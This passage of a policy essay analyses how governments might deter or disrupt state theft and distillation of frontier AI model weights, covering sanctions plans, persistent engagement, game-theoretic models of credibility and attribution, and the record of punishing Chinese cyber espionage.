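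### Plans to impose costs

The most detailed plan for punishing AI companies deals with distillation. Just Security proposes three phases of increasingly harsh penalties, with the US government stating at each phase what the companies must do to have them lifted. Starting with the heaviest sanctions would risk retaliation and leave no harsher penalty to threaten.

In the first phase, the Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on its Entity List. Suppliers would then need a licence to sell them controlled American technology, and the department would refuse by default. To list a company, the department needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard is far lower than a criminal court's, which supports Nye's point that attribution need not be perfect. But listing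 would not stop a company from renting chips abroad, and some Chinese companies have created new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed.

The second phase would address this with a presidential order under emergency economic powers. The order would bar American cloud companies from supplying the three laboratories with computing power for training. It would also freeze the American assets of the executives and engineers who ran the distillation campaigns, and of the services that supplied their fake accounts. Separate measures would restrict the laboratories' access to American investors and US defence procurement. In the third phase, the president would impose full blocking sanctions on the laboratories, which would automatically extend to any company they owned at least half of. Foreign cloud providers that continued to serve the laboratories would then risk sanctions themselves.

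Experience suggests that the first phase would hurt less than the later ones. The Commerce Department listed another Chinese developer, Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. The listing may have slowed the company down, but it did not put it out of business. Zhipu now trades as Z.AI and released a new open model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026.

Much of the plan could apply to stolen weights as well. The law would be simpler than for distillation, because breaking into a company to copy confidential files is a familiar offence, but the evidence would be harder to get. Anthropic traced 16 million distillation exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, whereas a skilled thief who copies weights may leave very little evidence behind. A government might therefore find it easier to punish distillation than the theft of a whole model, even though distillation does less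 damage.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, similarly argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that companies' own defences against distillation are necessary but insufficient, and that detection needs credible enforcement behind it. By mid-October 2026, Washington had shown little of the resolve that such plans require. It had put no Chinese company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

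Some of the toughest language comes with surprisingly little punishment. Mahmood's brief for the America First Policy Institute says the government "must go on offense" to counter and deter China's campaign, and then makes five recommendations:

- best practices against distillation, with information sharing between government and industry
- legal protection for employees who report security weaknesses
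- minimum security standards for all American AI developers
- simulated attacks on the companies by the National Security Agency
- a formal intelligence assessment of Chinese AI

None of these measures would punish China. Most would help to harden the laboratories, and Aschenbrenner or Arnold could have endorsed them. The intelligence assessment could be more useful for punishment, because it would examine how far the Chinese state supports the thefts, which a government needs to know before deciding whom to penalise.

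## The case for disrupting the thieves' operations

A hacking group rents servers, writes or buys malware, and studies the laboratory's staff and software before it copies a model's weights. Some strategists want the defending government to attack the operation during these preparations, because they expect a patient state to ignore threats and eventually get past good defences. The best-known version of this approach is persistent engagement, which means contesting an adversary's cyber operations continuously instead of threatening to respond to them. The US military's Cyber Command adopted it in 2018.

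### Why waiting is the wrong posture

Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Richard Harknett, a professor at the University of Cincinnati, set out the theory in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). Borders keep armies apart in peacetime, so a threat of force can prevent contact between them. But states connected by computer networks can reach each other's systems all the time, a condition that Fischerkeller and Harknett call constant contact, and no threat can end it. In a short summary of the argument, *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), Fischerkeller adds that skilled hackers can hide who they are, which leaves the defender unsure whom to threaten. He writes that the United States based its cyber strategy on deterrence and restraint in 2011 and was losing ground to rivals that acted without such restraint.

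Nye's comparison with crime suggests that constant contact doesn't by itself rule out deterrence. Fischerkeller and Harknett's better argument is that a defender who waits gives up the initiative. Networks change constantly, so new weaknesses keep appearing and no defence works for ever, while an attacker's tools and hidden access can stay useful for a long time. *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2018) describes Cyber Command's answer, which is to make American networks more resilient, operate as close as possible to the source of an attack ("defend forward"), and keep adversaries busy protecting their own systems so that they have fewer resources for breaking into others.

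### Agreed competition

Fischerkeller and Harknett do not expect this constant friction to end in war. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn noticed that two sides in a limited conflict often respect limits they have never negotiated, which he called agreed battle. In *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) apply his idea to everything between doing nothing and causing damage equivalent to an armed attack. They think states have tacitly accepted that upper limit because they would lose too much by crossing it. A war fought with cyberweapons would probably be long, expensive and inconclusive, and a victim of armed attack may lawfully respond with bombs and missiles.

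A state can still gain a great deal from many small successes that stay below the limit. Fischerkeller and Harknett cite China's theft of data on American military aircraft, including the F-35 fighter, which saved China money and time in developing its own weapons. Stealing a model would break nothing, so it would also stay below the limit.

Fischerkeller and Harknett say explicitly that "agreed" does not mean the United States accepts such theft. On their account, states have settled only the upper limit and are still working out what is acceptable beneath it, mainly by acting and watching how others react. If American operators disrupted every Chinese operation against an AI laboratory but left ordinary spying alone, China might gradually learn that model weights are off limits, without either government saying so. But this would be slow, and China could easily mistake a secret disruption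 for a technical failure.

Model theft also fits the theory awkwardly. Cyber Command wants to make most adversary activity inconsequential, which makes sense when a rival collects aircraft designs piece by piece over several years. But a frontier model's weights are valuable as a single set of files, so stopping nine out of ten attempts would still leave the rival with a model, although it would have to steal again when that model became outdated.

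### Deterrence by attacking the means of attack

In 2021 Erica Borghard, who opposed punishing Russia over SolarWinds, and Shawn Lonergan, a US Army Reserve officer, offered a different justification for similar operations. Both worked on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to devise a national cyber strategy. They agree that threats of punishment modelled on nuclear strategy suit cyberspace badly, but they still see a role for deterrence based on denial. This would include both better defences at home and counter-cyber operations, which target the adversary's ability to attack. Their model is conventional war, in which an army can deter an invasion by being able to defeat the invading force.

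Borghard and Lonergan therefore disagree with Fischerkeller and Harknett mostly about the purpose of disruption. Fischerkeller and Harknett reserve deterrence for armed conflict. Below that level, they assume the adversary will keep hacking, and they want to reduce what it achieves. Borghard and Lonergan want the adversary to conclude that some operations are not worth attempting.

Suppose a stolen model is worth $500 million to a state, and an operation to steal it costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of success. The state expects to gain $40 million. If American operators break up half of these operations before they reach the laboratory, the chance of success falls to 5%. If replacing lost tools and servers also doubles the cost, the expected gain falls to $5 million. Fischerkeller and Harknett could count this as progress, because the state succeeds half as often and pays twice as much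 per attempt. But the state still tries, so deterrence has failed. If the operators break up three-quarters of the operations, the chance falls to 2.5%, and a calculating state would give up because an attempt is worth only $12.5 million and costs $20 million.

An attacker would give up only if it knew the odds, so Borghard and Lonergan's version needs some publicity. In *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?*, Lonergan and Montgomery (2022) stress that having a capability, or even demonstrating it, may not be enough (Lonergan here is Erica Borghard, under her married name). The deterring state also has to communicate what it expects and what will follow if the other side ignores it. Lonergan and Montgomery judge persistent engagement insufficient for the range of attackers that the United States faces.

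### What disruption would mean for model theft

The theory predates today's frontier models, but its methods apply to protecting them fairly easily. American operators would search foreign networks for intrusion groups, identify the ones interested in AI companies, and pass what they learned to the laboratories. Groups such as SweetSpecter, which sent deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff, would be natural targets. The government could also publish the groups' malware or take down the servers they use to send emails and control infected machines.

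Cyber Command has been publishing adversaries' malware since 2018, a practice Borghard and Lonergan describe in *U.S. Cyber Command's Malware Inoculation*. When operators searching foreign networks for threats find malware, they post it on public sites such as VirusTotal. Companies can then repair the flaws it exploits and program their systems to recognise it, and nobody has to damage a foreign computer. Publication can also unsettle the group that wrote the malware, because the group learns that someone has been inside its networks and has to wonder what else they found.

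The same article reports that companies complain the information is sometimes stale by the time officials approve its release. Some operators of critical systems would also like a private warning before the public and the attacker find out. An AI laboratory has the same interest, since hearing about a phishing campaign a month after it ended would do little to help it.

Publishing malware helps most when a group uses the same tools against many victims. A tool built for a single laboratory may never turn up anywhere else, so nobody would discover it until the thief was already inside. Cyber Command also has to stay out of domestic networks. If a thief attacks from a rented server in Virginia, the FBI or the hosting company has to deal with it. Disruption also does nothing to stop theft by employees such as Linwei Ding, who needed no foreign servers to take Google's files. If disruption made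 hacking too difficult, a determined state would probably put more effort into recruiting people like him.

### What is known of the results

*The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* (Homeland Security News Wire, January 2026) credits Cyber Command with dismantling the Islamic State's online propaganda network, countering Russian election interference and disrupting ransomware gangs. The best-documented case is from the 2018 US midterm elections. Borghard and Lonergan describe how Cyber Command disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran online influence campaigns, and released samples of Russian government malware in the same month as the vote.

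None of these cases involved an AI laboratory or China. The same Homeland Security News Wire article argues that the approach will not work against China, whose military and intelligence hackers draw on a large network of contractors, universities and technology firms. If Cyber Command takes down one contractor's servers, other contractors can carry on. A programme to steal the best American model might be easier to disrupt than this suggests, because only the most skilled groups could carry it out, but China would protect those groups better than the rest.

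It is also hard to tell whether a disruption has worked. Governments keep most operations secret, and when a group goes quiet, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has given up or changed its tools. Even a count of attempted intrusions can mislead. Borghard and Lonergan point out that a rising count may look like failure when attackers are having to try harder to get in. By the same reasoning, a falling count may mean that they have found a method that works. The best measure would be the time and money a group spends resuming operations after each disruption, but only its managers would know that, and perhaps an intelligence agency reading their messages.

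### Whether disruption provokes

An American operator who enters a Chinese network to watch for hackers could use the same access to damage it. Chinese officials cannot reliably tell which the operator intends, so disruption can look like preparation for an attack. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, urged the United States to avoid pre-emptive cyber strikes on great powers and instead share intelligence and harden targets.

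Supporters of disruption reply that the feared escalation has not happened. Borghard and Lonergan make this case in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, arguing that cyberweapons are poorly suited to escalating a conflict. A government that wants to hit back may not have a suitable weapon ready and can't be sure what effect one would have. The same unreliability makes cyberweapons a weak threat, which helps explain why Borghard and Lonergan expect so little from punishment.

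The stability of the first three decades of constant contact in cyberspace may not be a good guide to the future. An article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, warns that this stability is likely to degrade as international crises multiply. Jim Miller and Neal Pollard, writing in Lawfare in 2019, were broadly sympathetic to persistent engagement but disputed the idea of an agreed competition confined to cyberspace. A government whose servers suddenly go offline can respond with trade restrictions or arrests, even if it does not want to start a war.

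Fischerkeller and Harknett concede that states may escalate by accident while the rules are unclear, and that a state that keeps losing ground has more reason to break out of the competition altogether. The second concession is uncomfortable in the case of AI, because successful disruption would help keep China behind. They also predicted that adversaries would at first respond to persistent engagement with alarming but minor attacks to frighten Washington into stopping, and they advised it to carry on. They may be right, but a government that follows this advice could dismiss early signs that it really is provoking an adversary.

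Disruption may also make everyone's software less safe. *A Response on Persistent Engagement and Agreed Competition* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2019) describes a strategy of continuously anticipating and exploiting vulnerabilities. The Atlantic Council notes that some critics worry that more frequent exploitation would harm the wider cyber ecosystem. If an American agency keeps a software flaw secret to enter Chinese networks, the flaw stays unpatched in American laboratories too, and a Chinese group may find it.

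### The US cyber strategy of 2026

The US government now officially favours disruption, along with punishment and denial. The first goal of the White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published on 6 March, is to shape adversaries' behaviour, and it says the government must "detect, confront, and defeat cyber adversaries before they breach our networks". It also promises punishment, through sanctions on foreign hacking companies and public exposure of online espionage, and denial, through stronger protection for data centres and AI models. The strategy uses the word "deter" only once, about AI tools for defending federal networks. It does not say what the government would do if another state stole a model.

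Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, sounded more supportive of punishment when he presented the strategy three days later. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Prioritizes Protection Against ‘Foreign Adversaries’* (2026), he included states that conduct espionage among those on whom the United States needs to "impose a consequence". MeriTalk's *Cairncross Highlights Next Steps for National Cyber Strategy* reports that he also spoke of changing the other side's "risk calculus". This is the language of deterrence, which Fischerkeller and Harknett had wanted to drop for this kind of competition.

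The strategy changes less than it claims. Each of its six goals mirrors earlier government policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). In *Resilience Without Capacity*, Humpal, Noyes and Valentine (2026) welcome the plan to disrupt hostile campaigns before they mature, but complain that the administration is cutting the capabilities the plan depends on. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps companies defend themselves, has lost staff and money. These cuts could especially harm laboratories, because intelligence about a planned theft is useful only if somebody passes it on in time.

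The White House has gone further in using private companies. In August 2026 the president issued a memorandum that, according to *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (Harding, 2026), directs the private sector to conduct offensive operations in cyberspace. Cairncross was still defending the programme at the end of September (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). The programme officially targets criminals, not governments, but *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that the two are difficult to tell apart in Russia. China's use of contractors creates a similar problem. An American company could take down what it believed was a criminal gang's server and find that it had attacked a Chinese intelligence operation.

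## Would a threat to punish model theft be believed?

Punishing a thief burdens the victim and doesn't recover the stolen weights. A thief that recognizes this may expect the victim to complain but do nothing more. In the deterrence condition, *sV* < *c* + *arL*, that expectation lowers *r*, the chance of a penalty once the victim has identified the thief. If the thief expects no penalty at all, threatening a larger one doesn't add any deterrence.

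### A game with two moves

Suppose that only one model is ever worth stealing. The thief first decides whether to steal it. If it does, the victim learns who did it and decides whether to punish the thief. To keep things simple, the theft always succeeds and costs nothing to attempt. The model is worth $1 billion to the thief, and losing it costs the victim $3 billion. Punishment would cost the thief $1.5 billion and the victim $200 million in lost trade.

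| What happens | Thief's result | Victim's result |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft, no penalty | +$1 billion | −$3 billion |
| Theft, then a penalty | −$500 million | −$3.2 billion |

Game theorists solve a game like this by starting from the last move. After the theft, the victim loses $3 billion in total if it does nothing and $3.2 billion if it punishes, so it does nothing. The thief expects this and steals. The threat fails even though the penalty would exceed the thief's gain.

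This result depends on the victim gaining nothing by punishing, which is close to true for model weights. A government can fight to regain lost territory, but as *AI Emergency Preparedness* points out, nobody can "unrelease" weights, so a government has few options after a theft and should put most of its effort into prevention.

Punishment can still bring three other benefits, according to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020). It may interrupt an ongoing attack, discourage later attacks by building a reputation for retaliating, or satisfy a desire for revenge. Interrupting a theft is little use once a copy of the model is abroad. Revenge may matter more than it seems, because a leader known for holding grudges makes a more believable threat than a calm one. But most of the case for punishing a model thief depends on reputation.

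### How reputation can restore the threat

Models go out of date, so suppose the thief has a new one to steal every year. Suppose also that it expects the victim to behave as it did last time. If the victim punishes, the thief stays away afterwards. If the victim lets one theft pass, the thief steals every year from then on. The victim now has to weigh the cost of punishing once, *k*, against the damage from every future theft, *D*. If *δ* is the weight it gives to next year's losses relative to this year's, punishing pays when

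*k* ≤ *δD*/(1 − *δ*), which is the same as *δ* ≥ *k*/(*k* + *D*)

With *k* at $200 million and *D* at $3 billion, the victim will punish as long as it gives next year at least 6% of the weight it gives this year, as almost any government does. The thief knows this and does not steal, so nobody pays for the penalty.

That is too optimistic, because a single punishment rarely ends spying. If it reduced the chance of theft in each later year by only five percentage points, it would save $150 million a year on average, and the required weight would rise to 57%. Many governments would still punish, but one facing an election within months might not.

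The threat also weakens if both sides know which theft will be the last. The victim won't punish that theft because it will have no reputation left to protect. It then has no reason to punish the second-to-last theft, since doing so can't deter the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier theft. A state that expected one theft to settle the AI race for good would have little reason to fear the victim's reputation, though such high stakes would also change other parts of the calculation.

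No theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed, so the United States has no record of punishing one or leaving one unpunished. A would-be thief has to judge from how it has responded to other kinds of spying. Libicki (2018), in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, thinks that leaders often begin by assuming an opponent would retaliate as they would themselves, then revise that estimate each time the United States passes up a chance to retaliate. He also thinks Washington might accept a small exchange of blows to keep its credibility with third parties. The penalty would have to be public to serve that purpose, because other potential thieves learn nothing from a secret one.

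### Spies on both sides

Siebens and Pytlak concede that a harsh penalty for espionage sets a precedent for punishing American spies. In the game, this raises *k*, what the victim loses by punishing.

States also hesitate to complain about things they do themselves. Kerttunen (2019), in *Beyond Punishment*, suggests this may be why few governments objected when Dutch intelligence reportedly broke into Moscow State University's systems, although he adds that the target was said to be a group of Russian cybercriminals.

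Governments don't tolerate all spying equally, though. Kerttunen contrasts the Dutch case with the theft of data from the Democratic Party's servers in 2016 and the attempt in 2018 to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Many governments condemned both as threats to national security or the international order. They could come to see the theft of a frontier model the same way. The comparison with the Democratic Party theft is imperfect, because the stolen emails were used to influence an election, while a thief might keep a stolen model to itself.

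Washington can also limit the precedent by defining the offence narrowly. While American models are ahead, American agencies gain relatively little from stealing Chinese ones, so a rule that covered only model weights would barely restrict them. China would therefore have little reason to accept the rule, and could respond to a penalty for weight theft by punishing some other kind of American spying. Indictments carry less of this risk because they would set no new precedent. As Siebens and Pytlak note, states usually treat foreign espionage as a crime under their own law even while practising it abroad.

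### Too weak to matter or too harsh to believe

A believable penalty may be too small to deter anyone. Libicki describes a "deterrence scale" on which each offence has a range of suitable reprisals. An attacker can tolerate anything below the range. The attacker does not expect the victim to carry out anything above it, because a powerful attacker can retaliate and the victim will not want a large fight over a small offence.

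For model theft, the range might be empty. The state in the earlier example spends $50 million on an attempt with a 20% chance of obtaining a model worth $1 billion, so it expects to gain $150 million. Suppose the victim has a 50% chance of identifying the state. The penalties and probabilities below are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

| Threatened penalty | Cost to the thief (*L*) | Chance the victim would carry it out (*r*) | Expected penalty (*arL*) |
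|---|---|---|---|
| Indicting the hackers | $10 million | 90% | $4.5 million |
| Sanctions on several AI companies | $500 million | 50% | $125 million |
| Broad trade sanctions | $5 billion | 4% | $100 million |

None of these threats outweighs the expected gain of $150 million. But if better security cut the chance of a successful theft to 15%, the expected gain would drop to $100 million, and the threat of sanctions on companies would be enough to outweigh it.

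Libicki thinks retaliation in kind largely avoids the problem of scale, because a cyberattack is an easily understood response to a cyberattack. Model theft has no such obvious response. Stealing a Chinese model in return would gain the United States little if its own were better, and wrecking a data centre would be a much more serious act than copying a file.

Libicki also considers cyberattacks poor threats because nobody can predict how much damage they will do. A leader bold enough to provoke the United States is probably an optimist who will assume the damage would be slight. The United States has also promised not to attack critical infrastructure in peacetime, which rules out many of the most painful targets. In 2018, Libicki noted that the country had never openly retaliated with a cyberattack. Threats of military force are no more believable, since Borghard and Lonergan (2019) expect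 governments to respond to cyber incidents with force only rarely.

The most severe threats may be more useful than this suggests. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, argues that even a small risk of escalation can deter if the outcome would be bad enough. Western troops in West Berlin could not have stopped the Red Army, but attacking them would have risked a general war. Blagden also expects a victim's resolve to rise with the severity of an attack, so a failure to punish minor hacks does not prove that a serious one would go unpunished. Both arguments are weaker for theft, which kills nobody and puts no troops in danger. But a government that believed it had lost its lead in AI might respond more strongly than its record suggests.

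### When the victim depends on the thief

In December 2025, the United States reportedly held back sanctions on a Chinese spy agency to protect a trade deal. The sanctions would have been a response to Salt Typhoon, a years-long China-linked espionage campaign against telecommunications companies in the United States and elsewhere. The hackers also got into the network of one state's Army National Guard.

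The *Financial Times* reported on 3 December that Washington had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security. According to doi.dk's *Sources* (2025), the newspaper relied on current and former US officials who spoke anonymously. Reuters' *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce* repeated the story but said Reuters could not immediately verify it. The White House did not immediately respond. A Treasury spokesperson declined to comment on the pause to Axios, while a US official said the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security". None of them confirmed or denied the story. The many other outlets that carried it were repeating the *Financial Times*, so they add no independent evidence.

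The public record fits the story well, however. Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025) recounts that on 30 October Washington agreed not to impose 100% tariffs on Chinese goods, and Beijing agreed to hold off on export licensing for rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Washington also postponed for a year a rule that would have extended trade restrictions to many affiliates of sanctioned Chinese companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China’s Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025). Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) observed that the administration had made no public response to Salt Typhoon, even though the hackers had reportedly broken into the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the administration had not publicly punished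 the campaign by early December, though the explanation for why it held back rests on anonymous sources.

A thief who supplies something the victim needs can make punishment very expensive. If China answered sanctions by cutting off rare earths, punishing it might cost the United States $2 billion instead of $200 million. A penalty that saved $150 million a year by discouraging later thefts would then take more than 13 years to pay for itself, far longer than any president stays in office. Beijing threatened countermeasures in the 2026 dispute over distillation.

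Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the pause. He told Axios that earlier administrations had also softened their line on China during economic negotiations, and that this one could still use indictments, visa restrictions or offensive cyber operations. He said it would be unfortunate if the pause were more than a short-term tactical decision.

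But a temporary pause can still help a thief, because a theft during trade talks would face a lower *r* than the same theft a year later. The cheaper measures Pearl mentioned may also fall below the useful part of Libicki's scale. Over a longer period, the United States could find other suppliers of rare earths, and China would also lose if the truce broke down. Dependence therefore makes punishment less likely but does not rule it out.

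### Penalties that apply anyway

Existing chip controls are a weak threat against a state, as they are against a company, because they apply whether or not the target steals. Kerttunen quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that threatened violence must be "avoidable by accommodation" to influence anyone. If a complete ban on advanced chips would cost China $10 billion a year and the existing controls already cost it $8 billion, Washington can threaten only the remaining $2 billion.

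Expecting future penalties anyway has the same effect. Suppose China sees a 25% chance of $500 million in sanctions after a theft, but a 20% chance of the same sanctions without one, because of some other dispute. The theft adds only five percentage points, so the threat is worth $25 million as a deterrent, not the $125 million it would appear to be worth if the 20% chance were ignored.

The obvious remedy is to relax some restrictions and threaten to restore them. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, while keeping controls on the more advanced Blackwell chips. Sales could have given Washington something to withdraw, but China had apparently not bought the chips by April 2026.

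Selling chips for leverage also raises *V*, because a thief needs chips to run a stolen model. If extra chips made the model worth $500 million more to a thief with a 20% chance of success, the expected gain from theft would rise by $100 million. The sales would then strengthen deterrence only if the threat to end them added more than $100 million to the expected penalty. Strict controls make a poor threat, but they lower *V*, so they can discourage theft as a form of benefit denial.

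Washington could also threaten to bring back the rule on affiliates that it postponed in October 2025. But it postponed the rule in exchange for Beijing's restraint on rare earths, and would probably lose that restraint if it brought the rule back.

Kerttunen would rather offer states rewards for good behaviour, such as technical cooperation and shared expertise, which they would lose by misbehaving. This is hard to apply to theft because a government can't easily tell that a rival has not stolen a model, so it might keep rewarding a state whose theft it had failed to detect.

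### When the victim is unsure who did it

So far the victim has always known who the thief was, or has had a fixed chance of finding out. Baliga and colleagues instead assume that the victim wants to punish the culprit, and ask what happens when it isn't sure who that is. In the early 2000s, for example, hackers took Army helicopter specifications, flight-planning software and designs for a NASA Mars orbiter from US networks, in a breach later called Titan Rain. The United States did not retaliate, and Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this to uncertainty about who was responsible. Investigators traced the intrusions to Chinese internet addresses, but anyone can route an attack through China, and American suspicion of China gives other attackers a reason to do so.

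The model has one defender and several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets a chance to attack. The defender sees either an alarm or nothing unusual and decides whom to punish, if anyone. It may see an attack that never happened, miss one that did, or blame the wrong attacker. Punishing the guilty party brings it a benefit *y*, while punishing an innocent one brings *y* − 1, which is a loss. It therefore punishes a suspect only if it puts the chance of guilt above 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, it has to be more than 75% sure.

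An attacker gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender punishes it. It attacks when

*x* > Σ(*π*₁ − *π*₀)*r*

For each kind of alarm, *π*₁ is the chance that it sounds after an attack, *π*₀ the chance that it sounds without one, and *r* the chance that the defender then punishes this attacker. The sum of *r*(*π*₁ − *π*₀) over all the alarms is how much attacking raises the attacker's risk of punishment. An attacker who would be punished anyway has less reason not to attack, just as China has less reason to fear chip controls that already apply.

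The model's main result is that more hacking by one state encourages hacking by others. If Russia starts hacking more, each new alarm looks more like Russia's work and less like anyone else's, so other states face less suspicion and hack more too. Baliga and colleagues cite the attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, for which Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses. Few states could use a stolen frontier model on a large scale, which limits the number of suspects. But smaller thieves could still avoid suspicion because investigators would suspect China first.

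Better attribution usually strengthens deterrence in the model. Deterrence improves when a defender reduces false alarms, detects more attacks that are easy to attribute, or detects more attacks of every kind without getting worse at identifying the attackers. In some cases, deterrence is stronger if the defender misses an attack than if it detects the attack but cannot identify the attacker, because unexplained attacks make the other evidence harder to interpret.

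For the same reason, detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the defender can't tell who carried them out. In one of their examples, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia and must be 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but it has one kind of alarm that only Saudi attacks set off. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. Iran then improves its sensors and catches every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss now set off the Saudi alarm. Iran can no longer trust that alarm and stops acting on it, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. This makes the other alarm, which mostly signals Israeli attacks, less reliable too. Iran ends up retaliating against nobody, and both rivals attack whenever they can. A similar problem could arise if an AI laboratory noticed many more intrusions but could identify few of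 the intruders.

Looking for conclusive proof can also backfire. In another example, a defender faces a single attacker and retaliates only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An alarm follows three-quarters of attacks, but also sounds a quarter of the time when there is no attack. The attacker strikes at 25 of every 100 opportunities, which produces about 19 real alarms and 19 false ones. An alarm is therefore as likely to be real as false, which is just enough to keep the defender willing to retaliate.

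Investigators then learn to recognise a snippet of code that only this attacker uses, and they find it in a quarter of its attacks. Another half set off an alarm but don't contain the snippet. If the attacker still struck 25 times, about 12 of the alarms without the snippet would be real and 19 false, so the defender would ignore them. The attacker sees that it can get away with more attacks, so it strikes 33 times instead of 25.

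Planting a secret passphrase in a model, as Banerjee suggests, could have this effect. Officials might dismiss other evidence of theft if a suspicious product failed to respond to the phrase. A thief who had removed the response would then be safer than if the developer had never planted the phrase.

For any given number of attacks, better evidence makes retaliation more accurate. It can still do harm because attackers know what the defender can detect, and the defender decides whether to punish only after the attack. In the model, a defender that could commit itself beforehand would deter more attacks, though it might do best to promise less retaliation in ambiguous cases. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) therefore recommends retaliating hard when the source of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't.

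Congress could make such a commitment for model theft by requiring sanctions whenever intelligence agencies attributed a theft to a state with high confidence. This would also help with the two-move game, because the president would no longer choose whether to punish after a theft. Presidents usually want the power to waive sanctions, though, and a waiver would bring back the problem of trade talks.

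Having a milder penalty available can also weaken the threat. In the model, adding a more damaging weapon always improves deterrence, but adding a less damaging one may undermine it, because an unsure defender is tempted to use the mild option instead of the severe one. Libicki similarly warns that a country that talks too much about one option may convince its rivals that it has given up on harsher ones. Just Security's plan to begin with export restrictions and escalate in phases faces this problem, because a company that expected Washington to stop at the first phase would treat that phase as the whole penalty.

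### What voters would support

A threat is easier to believe if the public would support carrying it out. Several researchers have tested for this support with survey experiments, in which they describe an attack to members of the public, vary the details, and compare the responses.

Jacquelyn Schneider describes, in 2018 slides for NSI, a research company that works for the US government, an experiment that gave Americans nine versions of an attack on a US power plant. The attackers used cyber, conventional or nuclear means and caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. Respondents said whether they would support air strikes in return. This design separates the effect of the weapon from the effect of the damage. Research that Schneider published with Sarah Kreps in 2019 suggests that Americans see cyber conflict as different in kind from conventional military operations. In her slides,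 Schneider advises the government to deter fewer things with more believable punishments, concentrating on states and specific targets. A threat limited to the theft of frontier weights would fit that advice well.

People seem cautious about cyber retaliation too. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports an experiment with 800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About 52% chose to de-escalate the crisis, 30% preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18% wanted a more escalatory response. The experiment can't show that a majority of Americans would de-escalate, because even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, and these volunteers were not a random sample. But the gap between 18% and the other 82% is far too large to be due to chance.

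Public confidence about the culprit also matters. In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das tested how attribution and the type of attack affected support for retaliation. Support was consistently higher when the two political parties agreed on who was responsible. A president who blamed China for a theft while the other party doubted the evidence would therefore find it harder to act. This would be a risk with model theft, because the best proof might come from intelligence sources that the government wanted to protect.

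These experiments are more informative about disruption than about theft. People notice when a power plant stops working, but stealing a model leaves the original running, kills nobody, and may never make the news. Support for air strikes or retaliatory hacking would probably be lower after a theft than in the experiments, especially if officials could describe the harm only as a lost lead over China.

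Public support for sanctions is harder to predict. Sanctions put no soldiers at risk, and some voters might see model theft as an attack on American industry. Others might care more about higher prices if China retaliated. A president can impose sanctions without much public demand for them, or withhold them despite considerable public anger. If the *Financial Times* was right about Salt Typhoon, the administration's decision depended much more on rare earths than on what voters would have supported.

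## Has punishment reduced state espionage before?

In the two years after the United States first charged Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, known Chinese break-ins fell by about 90%. This episode is the strongest evidence that penalties can restrain state hackers. But the fall had several possible causes, and by 2018 American officials said the thefts had resumed.

### The fall in Chinese hacking

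In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) for stealing trade secrets from companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. In April 2015 President Obama authorised sanctions on people and organisations involved in serious hacking, and that summer news reports suggested that his administration was about to use them against China. President Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September. *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief by Segal and Laskai, says that Beijing sent one of its most senior officials to negotiate because sanctions would have overshadowed the visit. On 25 September the two presidents agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security.

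The best figures on what the hackers did come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), in which the security firm FireEye tracks 72 groups it suspected of working in or for China. FireEye knew of about 60 break-ins in February 2013 and more than 70 in April 2014. In May 2016 it knew of fewer than five, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it had little commercial reason to report a decline.

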